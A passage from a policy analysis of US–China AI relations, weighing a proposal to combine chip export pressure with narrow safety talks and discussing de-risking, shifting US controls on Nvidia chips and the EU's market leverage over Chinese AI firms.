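McGuire would pair narrow safety talks with "maximum pressure" on chips. He thinks closing the loopholes could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then see American AI as a serious threat and accept limits in order to get some on the United States. He considers this better than helping China catch up and hoping it behaves, or waiting for a disaster like the Cuban missile crisis, which was followed within nine months by the Soviet-American hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

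The history offers some support for McGuire's plan, but the plan depends on several doubtful steps. After years of controls, the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind, so reaching his target of a two-year lead would require a large change. He says that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify, but expects China to comply later because better American models would detect cheating. Those models still couldn't inspect a site that nobody had found. It is also unclear why the United States would agree to limit itself once it had a two-year lead, especially under an administration that opposes international regulation of AI. If China doubted that the United States would do so, falling further behind would give it a reason to hide its programme and speed it up.

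Western policy on Russia, Iran and North Korea is closer to pressure without talks. Outsiders have learned more about their AI programmes from captured weapons and company records than from anything those governments disclosed because of sanctions.

### Where de-risking fits

Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States did not want to decouple from China economically: "We just need to de-risk." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had popularised the term in a speech in March 2023. Neither she nor Bessent presented de-risking as a way to make China more transparent.

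American policy is closest to McGuire's design, because Washington tightens controls while holding narrow safety talks. But it applies the pressure inconsistently: it restricted the H20, allowed it, then allowed the faster H200 and ten months later cut off large rentals. Chatham House says that such reversals leave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan unsure what to plan for. They also weaken both parts of the design, since Beijing may decide to wait for the next restriction to be lifted and may doubt that any concession it accepts will last.

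European officials keep their market rules formally separate from trade disputes, which resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's design, but they have no regular talks with China on frontier accidents or military AI for this separation to protect. Access to its market gives the EU some influence over Chinese companies, though not over the PLA. A company that wants European customers has a reason to answer the AI Office's questions, much as DeepSeek had a reason to satisfy the South Korean regulator.

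Neither Washington nor Brussels has publicly told Beijing which restrictions it would ease in return for which disclosures about military AI. Beijing therefore has no clear reason to think being more open would change how either treats it.
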